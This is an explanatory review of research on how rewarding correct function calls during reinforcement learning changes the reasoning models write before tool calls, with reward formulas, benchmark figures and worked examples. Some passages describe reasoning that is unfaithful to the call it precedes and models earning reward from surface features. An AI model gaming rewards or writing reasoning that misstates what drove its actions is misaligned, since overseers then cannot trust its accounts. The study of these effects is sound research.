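# How rewarding correct function calls changes the reasoning a model writes before each call

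## How models are trained to reason before a function call

Function calling, or tool use, is how a large language model operates external software. The model writes a function call, a short structured output that names one of the available functions and gives values for its arguments. A program then executes the call and usually returns the result to the model as text. With the right functions, a model can search the web, query a database or book a restaurant table.

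Many models write out their reasoning before a function call, usually between a pair of "think" tags. This text looks like an explanation of what the user wants, which function provides it, and what the arguments should be, so someone trying to find out why a call went wrong will read it. How much they can learn from it depends partly on how the model learned to write it. One popular method rewards the model for a correct call regardless of what the reasoning says. Most direct measurements of how this reward affects the reasoning come from studies published in 2025 and 2026 on open models with roughly 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

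### One request and its call

Suppose a user asks, "How much is 250 US dollars in euros?" The model sees this request together with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and its arguments. Say there are two. `get_weather` takes a city. `convert_from_usd` turns a sum in US dollars into another currency, and takes an `amount` (a number) and a `currency` (a three-letter code). A good output might begin with the reasoning "The user has 250 US dollars and wants euros. The tool needs a three-letter code, so the currency is EUR." After that comes the call:

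`{"name": "convert_from_usd", "arguments": {"amount": 250, "currency": "EUR"}}`

In many function calls, choosing the tool is easy and mistakes are more likely in the arguments, as when a model has to turn the user's word "euros" into the code "EUR". *R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a request for the weather in San Francisco, where the tool requires a city and a state. A model trained with a call reward alone named the right function in its reasoning but overlooked the format of the argument and produced an incomplete call.

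*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes some outputs from Tool-N1, a series of tool-calling models from the chipmaker Nvidia. Asked for a hair stylist in "Lafayette in Louisiana", the model wrote one sentence of reasoning, saying that it would use the provider-search function with the required city parameter. It then filled in the city as "Lafayette, LA". The call is fine, but the reasoning doesn't mention the abbreviation, which is about the only part of the call that the model had to work out.

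### How benchmarks score a call

Two benchmarks supply most of the accuracy figures in this field. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe one of them in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. BFCL scores a call using its abstract syntax tree, the nested structure a computer recovers when it parses code. Its single-turn items range from one tool and one call, through a choice among several tools, to several calls at once. It also includes "irrelevance" items, where no tool fits and the right response is to call nothing. "Non-live" items are synthetic or written by researchers, while "live" ones come from real users. According to the PyPI page for the benchmark's software, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, version 3 added multi-turn tasks, and version 4 added web search, memory management and sensitivity to format.

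The other benchmark, ACEBench, has 2,000 annotated entries in English and Chinese, according to *FAMA* (2026), a study of open-source agents. *CurateEvo* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for agents, describes its three parts: Normal covers basic calls, Special covers ambiguous or incomplete instructions, and Agent covers multi-turn interaction. The studies of pre-call reasoning mostly use the single-turn items of both benchmarks.

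Overall BFCL scores can be meaningfully compared only within a paper, not between papers. Before any further training, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 42 percent in one of the studies below, 66 percent in another and 77 percent in a third, at least partly because the three studies average over different portions of the benchmark.

### Imitating a teacher, or earning a reward

The older way to teach function calling is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests, have a stronger model write reasoning and a call for each, and train a smaller model to reproduce those outputs one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) took the reasoning for their SFT comparison from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues did the same, and Cheng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

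SFT trains the reasoning directly, since every token of the teacher's reasoning is a target, just as every token of the call is. But it trains the model to imitate the teacher's text, and the usual complaint is that the model learns nothing more. Qian and colleagues show an SFT model that has picked up its teacher's habit of writing "but wait" and still fails to reject a tool that does not suit the request. Zhang and colleagues call such imitation "pseudo reasoning".

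In reinforcement learning from a call reward, the model writes its own reasoning and call, a program compares the call with a reference answer, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The method needs only a dataset of requests and correct calls, without any written reasoning, and several such datasets already exist. Qian and colleagues drew 4,000 examples from three of them and split the multi-step dialogues into single steps, so that every step had a reference call to check against.

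Which works better? In most of the published comparisons the reward wins, by margins that vary enormously. Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct both ways on the same 4,000 requests and got 53 percent on BFCL from the reward against 42 percent from SFT. With the 7-billion-parameter version the gap was 58 to 37, and SFT had left the model worse than it started. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from Meta, there was no gap at all (44 percent each). Zhang and colleagues ran a closer race on 5,518 examples:

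| Training on the same 5,518 examples | Average BFCL accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT on calls alone | 81.47% |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and calls | 82.71% |
| SFT on half, then reinforcement learning on half | 83.17% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.24% |

The bottom row and SFT on teacher reasoning differ by only half a point, which is weak evidence for any conclusion, especially from single scores without error bars. The comparison between the top two rows may be more interesting, since adding a strong model's written reasoning to the training data raised the score by 1.2 points.

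Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with an all-or-nothing call reward, and it scored 56.7 percent on BFCL, compared with 47.1 percent for SFT. About 85 percent of that difference comes from the irrelevance items, where the correct response is to call no function. Accuracy on those items rose from 74 to 99 percent, so a good part of what this small model learned from the reward was when not to make a call. On the non-live items, it did no better than the SFT model.

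### The two standard rewards

Most later work borrows its reward from Qian and colleagues or from Zhang and colleagues, or compares itself with one of them.

Qian and colleagues add a format score to a correctness score. The format score is 1 if all the required fields appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness score gives credit for getting parts of a call right. Write $G_1, G_2, \ldots$ for the reference calls and $P_j$ for the model's call that the scoring program pairs with $G_j$ (it chooses the pairing that gives the highest total). Three quantities enter:

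$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{j} \frac{|K_j \cap M_j|}{|K_j \cup M_j|}$$

$$r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{j} \sum_{k \in K_j} \mathbb{1}\big[P_j[k] = G_j[k]\big]$$

Here $N_G$ and $N_P$ are the sets of tool names in the reference and in the model's output, while $K_j$ and $M_j$ are the sets of argument names in $G_j$ and $P_j$. So $r_{\text{name}}$ measures the overlap in tool names, $r_{\text{param}}$ measures the overlap in argument names, and $r_{\text{value}}$ counts the arguments whose values match exactly. The sum of the three, divided by the largest sum possible and stretched to run from −3 to 3, is the correctness score:

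$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3, \qquad S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_j |K_j|$$

With the format score on top, the total lies between −3 and 4.

The reward in Tool-N1 is much blunter:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the format is correct and the call matches the reference} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An output matches if it names the right tool and gives the right value for every argument, in any order. A single wrong value reduces the reward to zero.

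The two teams disagree about partial credit. When Zhang and colleagues gave Tool-N1-7B 0.2 for a correct format and another 0.2 for the right function name, its BFCL average fell from 84.8 to 82.6 percent. They suspect that the model was earning easy reward for surface features. When Qian and colleagues instead scored the set of calls as all right or all wrong, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 46 to 37 percent, which they attribute to a signal too sparse to learn from. The two teams give partial credit for different things, so both could be right. Cheng and colleagues trained four models with each team's reward. On BFCL, the all-or-nothing reward produced higher scores for the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, while the graded reward did better for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama-3.2-3B.

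Both teams treat the reasoning the same way. Their prompts tell the model to think inside the tags before calling a function, and their format checks require the tags. Neither reward formula scores the text between the tags, so both, as written, would accept an empty pair.

### From a score to a change in the text

A reward is only a number at the end of an output. Both teams turn it into training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each request the model writes a group of complete outputs, or rollouts: four in ToolRL, five in Tool-N1. Each rollout's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage, which says how far it stands above or below its own group:

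$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

($G$ is now the number of rollouts.) Training then adjusts the model to increase this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{L_i}{|o_i|}\right]$$

$$L_i = \sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big\}$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

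In the formula, $L_i$ adds up one contribution from each token of rollout $i$. Here $q$ is the request with its tool list, $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the rollout, and $|o_i|$ is the rollout's length. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives that token divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the rollout. If the advantage is positive, making the token more probable increases the objective until the ratio reaches $1+\epsilon$, where clipping removes any further gain. If the advantage is negative, making the token less probable increases the objective until the ratio falls to $1-\epsilon$. The last term in $L_i$ penalises drift from an earlier version of the model. Qian and colleagues drop this term, and Zhang and colleagues give it a weight of 0.001.

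$A_i$ has no index $t$ because each rollout has a single advantage, which applies to every token from the start of the reasoning to the closing bracket of the call. The papers on tool use write the ratio for the whole output instead of for each token, but they also use one advantage per rollout. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims with visual tools, still uses the same scheme.

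*DeepSeekMath* also compares this method with SFT. Both adjust the probability of each token in a text, scaled by a coefficient. In SFT the text is the teacher's and the coefficient is always 1, while in GRPO the text is the model's own and the coefficient is the advantage, leaving aside the clipping and the penalty. A reward for correct calls therefore adjusts the probability of the reasoning tokens too, even though the advantage is computed from the call and not from the reasoning.

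GRPO can also reward the reasoning itself. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, and Cheng and colleagues add reward terms for the reasoning to the reward for the call. Both methods need a way to judge the reasoning text, an extra step that rewarding only the call avoids.

### Four rollouts for the currency request

Suppose the model writes four rollouts for the 250-dollar example, all with the tags in place, and the reference call is the one given earlier. The table shows the score each rollout would get under the two rewards.

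| Reasoning | Arguments in the call | ToolRL reward | ToolRL advantage | Tool-N1 reward | Tool-N1 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The user has 250 US dollars and wants euros, whose code is EUR." | amount 250, currency "EUR" | 4 | +0.86 | 1 | +1 |
| "I will call the tool." | amount 250, currency "EUR" | 4 | +0.86 | 1 | +1 |
| "The user wants to know what 250 dollars is in euros." | amount 250, currency "euros" | 2.5 | −0.12 | 0 | −1 |
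| "I will convert the dollars." | amount 25, no currency | 0.25 | −1.59 | 0 | −1 |

With one reference call and two arguments, $S_{\max}$ is $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$. A fully correct call scores all 4 points, for a correctness of 3 and a total reward of 4. The call with "euros" has the right tool, the right argument names and one right value, so it scores 3 points, for a correctness of 1.5 and a total of 2.5. The call without a currency gets 1 point for the tool, half a point for naming one of the two arguments, and nothing for values. It scores 1.5 points, for a correctness of −0.75 and a total of 0.25. The advantages are calculated from the four rewards, which have a mean of 2.69 and a standard deviation of 1.53.

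"I will call the tool" would fit any request, yet it receives the same advantage as the specific reasoning. Because the objective divides by length, each token of the shorter output gets somewhat more weight. The sentence about 250 dollars and euros is specific and true, but training makes it slightly less likely under the ToolRL reward and much less likely under the Tool-N1 reward, because a bad currency code followed it.

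If all four calls had been correct, the rewards would have been equal and every advantage would have been zero. The model would then have learned nothing from the group, however good or bad the reasoning was.

### Length, input dependence, usefulness and faithfulness

This kind of training can make the reasoning better or worse in at least four respects, which can change independently.

Length is the easiest property of the reasoning to measure. The reasoning often gets shorter when a model is rewarded for correct calls, and Qian and colleagues tried adding a reward for longer reasoning. But token count is a poor measure of content, since reasoning can be long and generic or short and exact.

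Input dependence is how much the reasoning reveals about which request produced it. Researchers measure it with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If there are eight equally likely requests, reasoning that always identifies the right one carries three bits of information, while reasoning that reads "I will call the tool" every time carries none.

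Usefulness is whether the reasoning raises the chance of a correct call, for the model that wrote it or for a different one. Cheng and colleagues measure it by handing the text to a second model, the "student":

$$\text{usefulness} = v(R \mid Q, T) - v_{\text{base}}(Q, T)$$

Here $v(R \mid Q, T)$ is the student's success rate on request $Q$ with tools $T$ when it continues from the reasoning $R$, and $v_{\text{base}}$ is its success rate without that reasoning. If the student gets the call right in four of five attempts with the reasoning and two of five without it, the score is +0.4. A negative score means the student did better without the reasoning.

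Reasoning is faithful if it states the considerations that actually determined the call. Faithfulness and usefulness are the easiest of these properties to confuse, because good reasoning should have both. In the rollout that says the code for euros is EUR, the sentence is useful because a student model would probably make the correct call after reading it. It might still be unfaithful. The model may have been certain to write "EUR" from the moment it processed the request, regardless of that sentence, or it may have written "EUR" because that is the most common code in its training data. If the model instead reasons "The user wrote euros, so the currency is euros" and makes the bad call for that reason, its reasoning is faithful but would lead a student model to make the same mistake.

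Sometimes the written reasoning visibly disagrees with the call. In another output that Zhang and colleagues print, the model answers a question about a drone that flies from (5, 7) to (10, 15) and then to (20, 25). In its reasoning, the model correctly plans to compute the length of each leg and add the two, which are about 9.4 and 14.1 units. Its calls instead pass the coordinates (5, 7) and (20, 25) to a function that measures distance from the origin, which would return about 8.6 and 32.0. The plan in the text did not produce those arguments. Most cases are harder to judge, because a call that agrees with the reasoning could have come from that reasoning or from somewhere else.

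## How the length of the reasoning changes during training

When a model is rewarded for correct single-turn function calls, its reasoning usually gets shorter or stays about the same length. On tasks where the model makes several calls before it answers, some models write more as training goes on and others write less. Some studies count only the reasoning tokens, while others count everything the model writes, including the calls, so a longer response doesn't always contain longer reasoning.

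### Single-turn function calls

Cheng and colleagues published the most direct measurement of how training changes reasoning length. They counted reasoning tokens over the 3,475 cases in their BFCL test set for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as released and after several kinds of training. The percentages below compare each trained model with its released version.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, tokens | Change | Qwen2.5-3B, tokens | Change |
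|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 119 | | 245 | |
| SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning and calls | 178 | +50% | 377 | +54% |
| All-or-nothing call reward | 99 | −17% | 143 | −42% |
| Graded call reward from ToolRL | 92 | −22% | 147 | −40% |

Imitating GPT-4o lengthened the reasoning of both models by about half. Both call rewards shortened it, Qwen's much more than Llama's. (R2IF's own reward, which also scores the reasoning, left it longer than in the released models.)

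The released model may be the wrong baseline, though. Cheng and colleagues start their own method from an SFT model, but they don't state whether the two call-reward models started there too. If those models did, the call rewards shortened the reasoning by 45 to 48 percent for Llama and by about 61 percent for Qwen. The reasoning got shorter with either baseline, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

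The averages also include BFCL's irrelevance items, where the correct response is to make no call. Llama got 54 percent of these right before training and 86 to 90 percent after training with the call rewards. If turning a request down takes fewer words than working out arguments, some of the drop in Llama's reasoning length comes from turning down more requests, and the reasoning before its calls shrank by less than the table's averages did. This explanation works less well for Qwen, which already got 92 percent of the irrelevance items right before training. After the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen also did slightly better on the items that need a call, so it can't simply have stopped making calls.

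These experiments prompt the model to name the function and then comment on each argument. That may be why the average lengths stay near or above 100 tokens instead of falling to the single sentence that Tool-N1 wrote for the hair stylist.

To train Tool-N1, Zhang and colleagues applied their all-or-nothing reward directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They plotted the average length of the whole response, including both reasoning and call, over the course of training. The 7B model's responses stayed roughly the same length throughout, while the 14B model's gradually shrank to a similar length. Both models became more accurate on validation data over the same period. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that used the same kind of reward on other tasks and saw responses grow. They suggest that a moderate length is enough for an accurate call and that more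 reasoning adds little.

A flat curve for the length of the whole response is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same length. If the model's early calls left out arguments and its later ones included them, the calls got longer and the reasoning must have got shorter. Still, in both studies, the model that started out wordier shortened the most, and the two models ended up closer in length. Llama and Qwen were 127 tokens apart as released and about 50 apart after training with either call reward.

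### Longer reasoning before the calls that remain

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, measured the length of the reasoning before each call in a multi-step task and found that it grew in two of three runs. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which reads both images and text, to answer questions about charts, geometry figures and photographs. Its two tools were Zoom, which enlarges part of the image, and Code, which runs Python.

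Before reinforcement learning, each model went through SFT on one of three datasets of 2,000 examples each. A quarter of the examples use no tool and are the same in all three datasets. The rest make one call each in the Low dataset, two or three in Medium, and at least four in High. The examples are roughly similar in length, so more calls leave less room for reasoning before each one. That reasoning averages 623 tokens in Low, 302 in Medium and 161 in High.

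All three models then went through the same 32 GRPO updates, which rewarded only the final answer and gave no direct credit for a correct call. In the Medium run, the reasoning before the first call grew from 306 to 391 tokens on average, and in the High run from 266 to 385. The reasoning before later calls changed less. In the High run, it grew from 147 to 162 tokens before the second call and from 156 to 179 before the third. In the Low run, the reasoning hardly changed.

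These averages cover only the rollouts that called a tool, and in two of the runs such rollouts became rare. In the High run, their share fell from 62 to 8 percent. The average could therefore have risen without the reasoning in any rollout getting longer. Suppose 62 of 100 rollouts call a tool, with 8 of them averaging 385 tokens before the first call and the other 54 averaging 248. The average across all 62 is 266. If those 54 stop calling tools, the average rises to 385, although the reasoning in the remaining 8 has not changed in length.

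Hu and colleagues explain why the model would give up its tools. In their idealised description of training, the share $I$ of rollouts that call a tool changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

where $C$ is the accuracy of the rollouts that call a tool and $D$ the accuracy of those that don't. Tool use therefore declines whenever it goes with more wrong answers. After SFT on High, the model answered 43 percent of the benchmark questions correctly with tools available and 64 percent with the tools removed, so training had good reason to discourage them. The Low model did equally well with and without tools (59 and 60 percent), and by the end of training it was using them somewhat more than before.

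Reasoning grew longer in Medium and High, where tool use fell, but not in Low. This is the pattern one would expect if the growth came only from the loss of calls that had brief reasoning. But Low also had the longest reasoning in its SFT examples, and Hu and colleagues think its reasoning was already long enough. The three runs don't show which explanation is right.

Hu and colleagues have better evidence that the reasoning improves accuracy in this task. They ranked the High examples by average reasoning length per call and kept the 16 percent with the longest reasoning as a new SFT dataset. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on this selection averaged 69.6 percent accuracy over three training runs, against 67.5 percent for the full High dataset. In another test, they deleted sentences from the middle of the reasoning before each call and left the questions, calls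 and answers unchanged. Accuracy fell from 67.9 to 65.9 percent, even though training on the shortened reasoning made twice as many passes through the examples.

One of their examples, a question about a revenue chart, shows the reason fairly clearly. The High model mistook the 4G revenue, 540, for the year's total and had Code divide by it. The model trained on the longer reasoning first added up the revenue from all four network generations, got 815, and had Code divide by that. Code will do either division correctly, so choosing the right one depends entirely on the reasoning.

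### Whole responses on longer tasks

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SITUATEDTHINKER*, report that reasoning grew longer from a very different starting point. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, and gave them a Wikipedia search tool and a Python interpreter. The tasks were mathematics and "multi-hop" questions, which require the model to find one fact before it can look up the next. The reward depended on the final answer and the format of the response.

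Responses grew steadily longer during training and contained more successful tool calls and more passages in which the model reconsidered what it had written. Each extra call adds text, so response length alone doesn't show how much the reasoning before each call grew. The 14B model wrote shorter responses and searched less than the 8B model, which Liu and colleagues attributed to its greater knowledge.

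In *VLA-Thinker* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the average response gradually became shorter during reinforcement learning, while the success rate rose from about 82 to about 96 percent. The model, OpenVLA-OFT, controls a robot arm and can use a tool to zoom in on the camera image. It is built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. Wang and colleagues first trained it with SFT on reasoning written by a larger Qwen model, then used GRPO to reward it for completing the task, with a small additional reward for the correct format. According to them, the SFT examples had taught the model to zoom in even on simple scenes and to reason redundantly, and reinforcement learning removed both habits.

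*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) trained an agent for long medical searches with two stages of SFT, then reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, its responses also got steadily shorter as the reward rose, which the paper attributes to fewer redundant searches. The measurement again covers the whole response, so the agent may have reasoned just as much before each search it still made.

Imitating a teacher can also lengthen the responses of models that already reason at length. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from R2IF's, used the 4- and 30-billion-parameter "Thinking" versions of Qwen3. On hard competition mathematics with a Python tool available, these models wrote an average of 15,300 and 17,100 tokens per problem, respectively, and almost never called the tool.

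The team then trained the 4B model to imitate solutions by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The 4B model's responses grew to 37,200 tokens, with about 29 calls each. When it imitated MiniMax-M2.7 instead, they grew to 68,300 tokens, with only 1.2 calls per response. Both increases came from SFT, before any reinforcement learning. They show how much the choice of teacher can change the length at which reinforcement learning begins, but not how a reward changes that length.

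### What separates shortening from lengthening

| Study | Model before reinforcement learning | Task | What was counted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, as released or after SFT | Single-turn calls | Reasoning | Shorter |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Single-turn calls | Whole response | About flat |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Single-turn calls | Whole response | Shorter |
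| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B after SFT | Questions about images | Reasoning before each call | Longer in two runs, flat in one |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base and 14B-Base | Multi-hop questions and maths | Whole response | Longer |
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT after SFT | Robot manipulation | Whole response | Shorter |
| *QuarkMedSearch* | Search agent after SFT | Long medical searches | Whole response | Shorter |

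Training on long tasks doesn't always lengthen the reasoning. The robot tasks can run to hundreds of steps and the medical searches are also long, yet both models came to write less. Nothing in the table contradicts the idea that short tasks shorten the reasoning. In the studies that count whole responses, length and the number of calls mostly rise and fall together, so much of the difference in length between these studies may come from how often the model calls a tool.

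How much a model writes at the start of training affects how that length changes, and there is more evidence for this outside tool use. In *CodeReasoner* (2025), which trains models to reason about what a program does, SFT left the model with long and repetitive reasoning, and GRPO then shortened it. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) reports declining length for three models that already tended to check and revise their own work. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did so less, and its responses first shrank, as training removed needlessly long chains of steps, and then grew again.

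*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes six cases in which small models that write their reasoning as an executable graph were trained with SFT and then with the paper's own version of GRPO. In the three cases that began above 600 tokens, the reasoning shrank by 42 to 68 percent. Of the three that began below 450, two grew (by 12 and 40 percent) and one shrank by 6 percent. The lengths seem to move towards some middle value, but six cases picked out for discussion are a small sample, and the paper notes that ordinary reasoning tends to grow under ordinary GRPO. Starting token count alone doesn't explain the changes either, since Qwen3-4B's reasoning grew from 428 tokens on one set of maths problems and shrank slightly from 248 on another. If starting length matters, it probably matters relative to what the task needs.

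The examples used for SFT largely set that starting length, as the 50 percent increases in the BFCL table show, and also teach the model how often to call a tool. The runs by Hu and colleagues are the best evidence of the SFT data's effect, because they differed only in that data, and the reasoning grew in two and stayed flat in the third. But knowing that a model went through SFT first isn't enough to predict whether its reasoning will get longer or shorter. The robot, Medium and High models all went through SFT, but the robot model came to write less, while the other two ended with longer average reasoning before the calls they still made.

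The most promising explanation is that length depends on how much the model has to work out for itself. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) comes closest to testing this cleanly, although it isn't about tool use. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the model Hu and colleagues used, with a single algorithm on two mixtures of data. Responses became much shorter when the model trained on ViRL39k, a dataset of questions about images, but grew longer when the training data also included DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of maths problems. The model and algorithm were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

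Other results without tools support the same conclusion. In *Re²* (2026), a standard method related to GRPO made a model's reasoning steadily longer, as the model checked and corrected its work and switched approaches more often. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO reduced response length almost to zero, because short answers with no reasoning were enough to earn the reward.

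Tools complicate this, since they can take over part of the work. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) measured how much three models reasoned about maths problems with and without tools, with no training in between:

| Model | Reasoning tokens with tools | Accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | −31% | −4.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −4% | +4.0 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | −43% | +10.5 points |

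The coding model used the tool for much of its work and performed better as a result. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct also reasoned much less, but it seems to have dropped some reasoning that it needed. So how much reasoning a model still needs depends on how well it uses the tool as well as on the tool itself.

This explanation risks being circular, because any change in response length can be attributed afterwards to how much reasoning the task needed. A proper test would keep the model, the SFT data and the reward fixed, and vary only how much the model must work out to fill in the arguments. In the currency example, it could compare requests that contain the code "EUR" with requests that mention only the country the user is travelling to. None of these studies ran such a test.

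For single-turn calls, the evidence on larger models is indirect. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested tool selection with the built-in thinking mode on and off, using F1, a score that penalises both wrong tools and missing ones. Thinking lowered the score from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.423 to 0.388 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.461 to 0.268 for Qwen3.6-27B. A call reward would do little to reinforce reasoning that makes tool selection worse. But the test doesn't cover filling in the arguments, which is often harder than choosing the tool and may benefit more from thinking. It also compares two modes of a finished model, so it can't show how training with a call reward would change the length of the reasoning in models of this size.

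## Why a reward that ignores the reasoning still changes it

A call reward can change the reasoning because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout. Reasoning that tends to come before correct calls becomes more likely, even if it did nothing to produce them. Whether the reasoning gets shorter or longer depends mostly on which rollouts succeed. Some versions of GRPO also divide by the length of the response, which separately affects reasoning length.

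### Reasoning that accompanies correct calls

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for the currency request, four with one sentence of reasoning and four with a long paragraph. Three of the short rollouts and one of the long ones give the correct code, "EUR". With Tool-N1's all-or-nothing reward, each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the short rollouts and −2 for the long ones, so training makes short reasoning more likely.

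The reward changes the reasoning token by token. After the first sentence, the short rollouts have the tag that closes the reasoning, while the long ones begin another sentence. Reinforcing the short rollouts makes the closing tag more probable at that point. The same weights produce the reasoning for every request, so the model may also stop reasoning early on other requests.

The equation that Hu and colleagues used for the decline of tool use also fits this case. If $s$ is the share of short rollouts, then in the same idealised description

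$$\frac{ds}{dt} = s(1-s)(C_{\text{short}} - C_{\text{long}})$$

where $C_{\text{short}}$ and $C_{\text{long}}$ are the accuracies of the short and long rollouts. Short reasoning spreads whenever it goes with more correct calls, whatever the reason. Perhaps long reasoning introduces mistakes. Or perhaps the model writes more when it has already misread the tool's description, in which case a shorter version would have failed as well. Training shortens the reasoning either way.

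GRPO compares a rollout only with others for the same request, so short reasoning can spread in this way only if it does better than longer reasoning on the same request. Hard requests may well lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, but that wouldn't explain the spread.

For function calling, that accuracy gap is inferred from the shortening that Cheng and colleagues measured. The most direct measurement of such a gap comes from a very different task, proposing research ideas, for which Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. One prompt asked for ways to improve a program that trains a small maths model, and another for ways to improve the training of a small general language model. In each rollout, the model wrote a thinking trace and then an idea. An automated system received only the idea, turned it into code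 and ran the experiment. The reward was the maths model's accuracy or, for the other prompt, one divided by the language model's loss (a measure of its prediction error). An idea that failed to run earned zero. As with a call reward, nothing in the thinking trace affected the score directly.

On both prompts, the thinking traces quickly got shorter while the ideas stayed about the same length. In the first 20 epochs of training, the 30 percent of ideas with the longest traces were consistently less likely to run successfully than the 30 percent with the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer thinking goes with more complex ideas, which are harder to implement, and that the model came to think less because simpler ideas received higher rewards.

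The ideas themselves shifted in a way that fits this explanation. At the start of training on the language-model prompt, 51 of 128 ideas were one of two common, simple changes. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The average reward rose, but the best reward in each epoch showed no clear improvement.

Each experiment used a single prompt, so differences between prompts can't explain the gap in success. Si and colleagues observed the gap and the shortening together, but didn't test whether one caused the other. Function calling also differs from proposing research, where a model can get more reward by switching to ideas that need less thought. A model asked to convert 250 dollars into euros has one correct call to make and can't swap it for an easier one.

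### Dividing by the length of the response

The GRPO objective given earlier divides each rollout's contribution by its length $|o_i|$, so each token has weight $A_i/|o_i|$, leaving aside the average over rollouts. The table shows this weight in a short and a long rollout for the highest and lowest ToolRL advantages from the currency example.

| Call | Advantage | Length in tokens | Weight per token |
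|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.86 | 50 | +0.0172 |
| Correct | +0.86 | 200 | +0.0043 |
| Wrong | −1.59 | 50 | −0.0318 |
| Wrong | −1.59 | 200 | −0.0080 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones. At the point where the 50-token rollout stops, the 200-token rollout continues. If both rollouts are correct, stopping gets four times as much reinforcement as continuing, although neither choice led to a better call. If both are wrong, stopping gets four times the penalty, so continuing becomes relatively more likely.

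Within a group, these two effects can cancel. Suppose a group has one short and one long correct rollout (advantage +1 each), and one short and one long wrong rollout (−1 each). Stopping gets +0.02 from the correct short rollout and −0.02 from the wrong short one. Going on gets +0.005 from the correct long rollout and −0.005 from the wrong long one, so both totals are zero. The effects cancel for any number of correct rollouts, provided that short rollouts are as accurate as long ones, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero.

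*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* likewise notes that positive and negative contributions roughly balance within one GRPO step, and concludes that the bias does not greatly affect GRPO training. It considers the bias more serious in GSPO, a related algorithm that applies clipping to whole responses and so clips many more tokens.

The cancellation fails once the reasoning makes success or failure likely. After the model writes "so the currency is euros", almost every continuation ends in a bad call. The advantages are then mostly negative, so dividing by length favours longer continuations. After "the code is EUR", the advantages are mostly positive, so dividing by length favours shorter ones. Wrong responses could therefore grow longer while correct ones shrink, with little change in the average length. This is an inference from the formula, but it fits what Liu, Chen and colleagues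 found.

Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on maths questions, starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and rewarding only the final answer. Responses grew longer with both algorithms while the reward was rising. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On the test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were much shorter than GRPO's. Since Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from removing the division by length.

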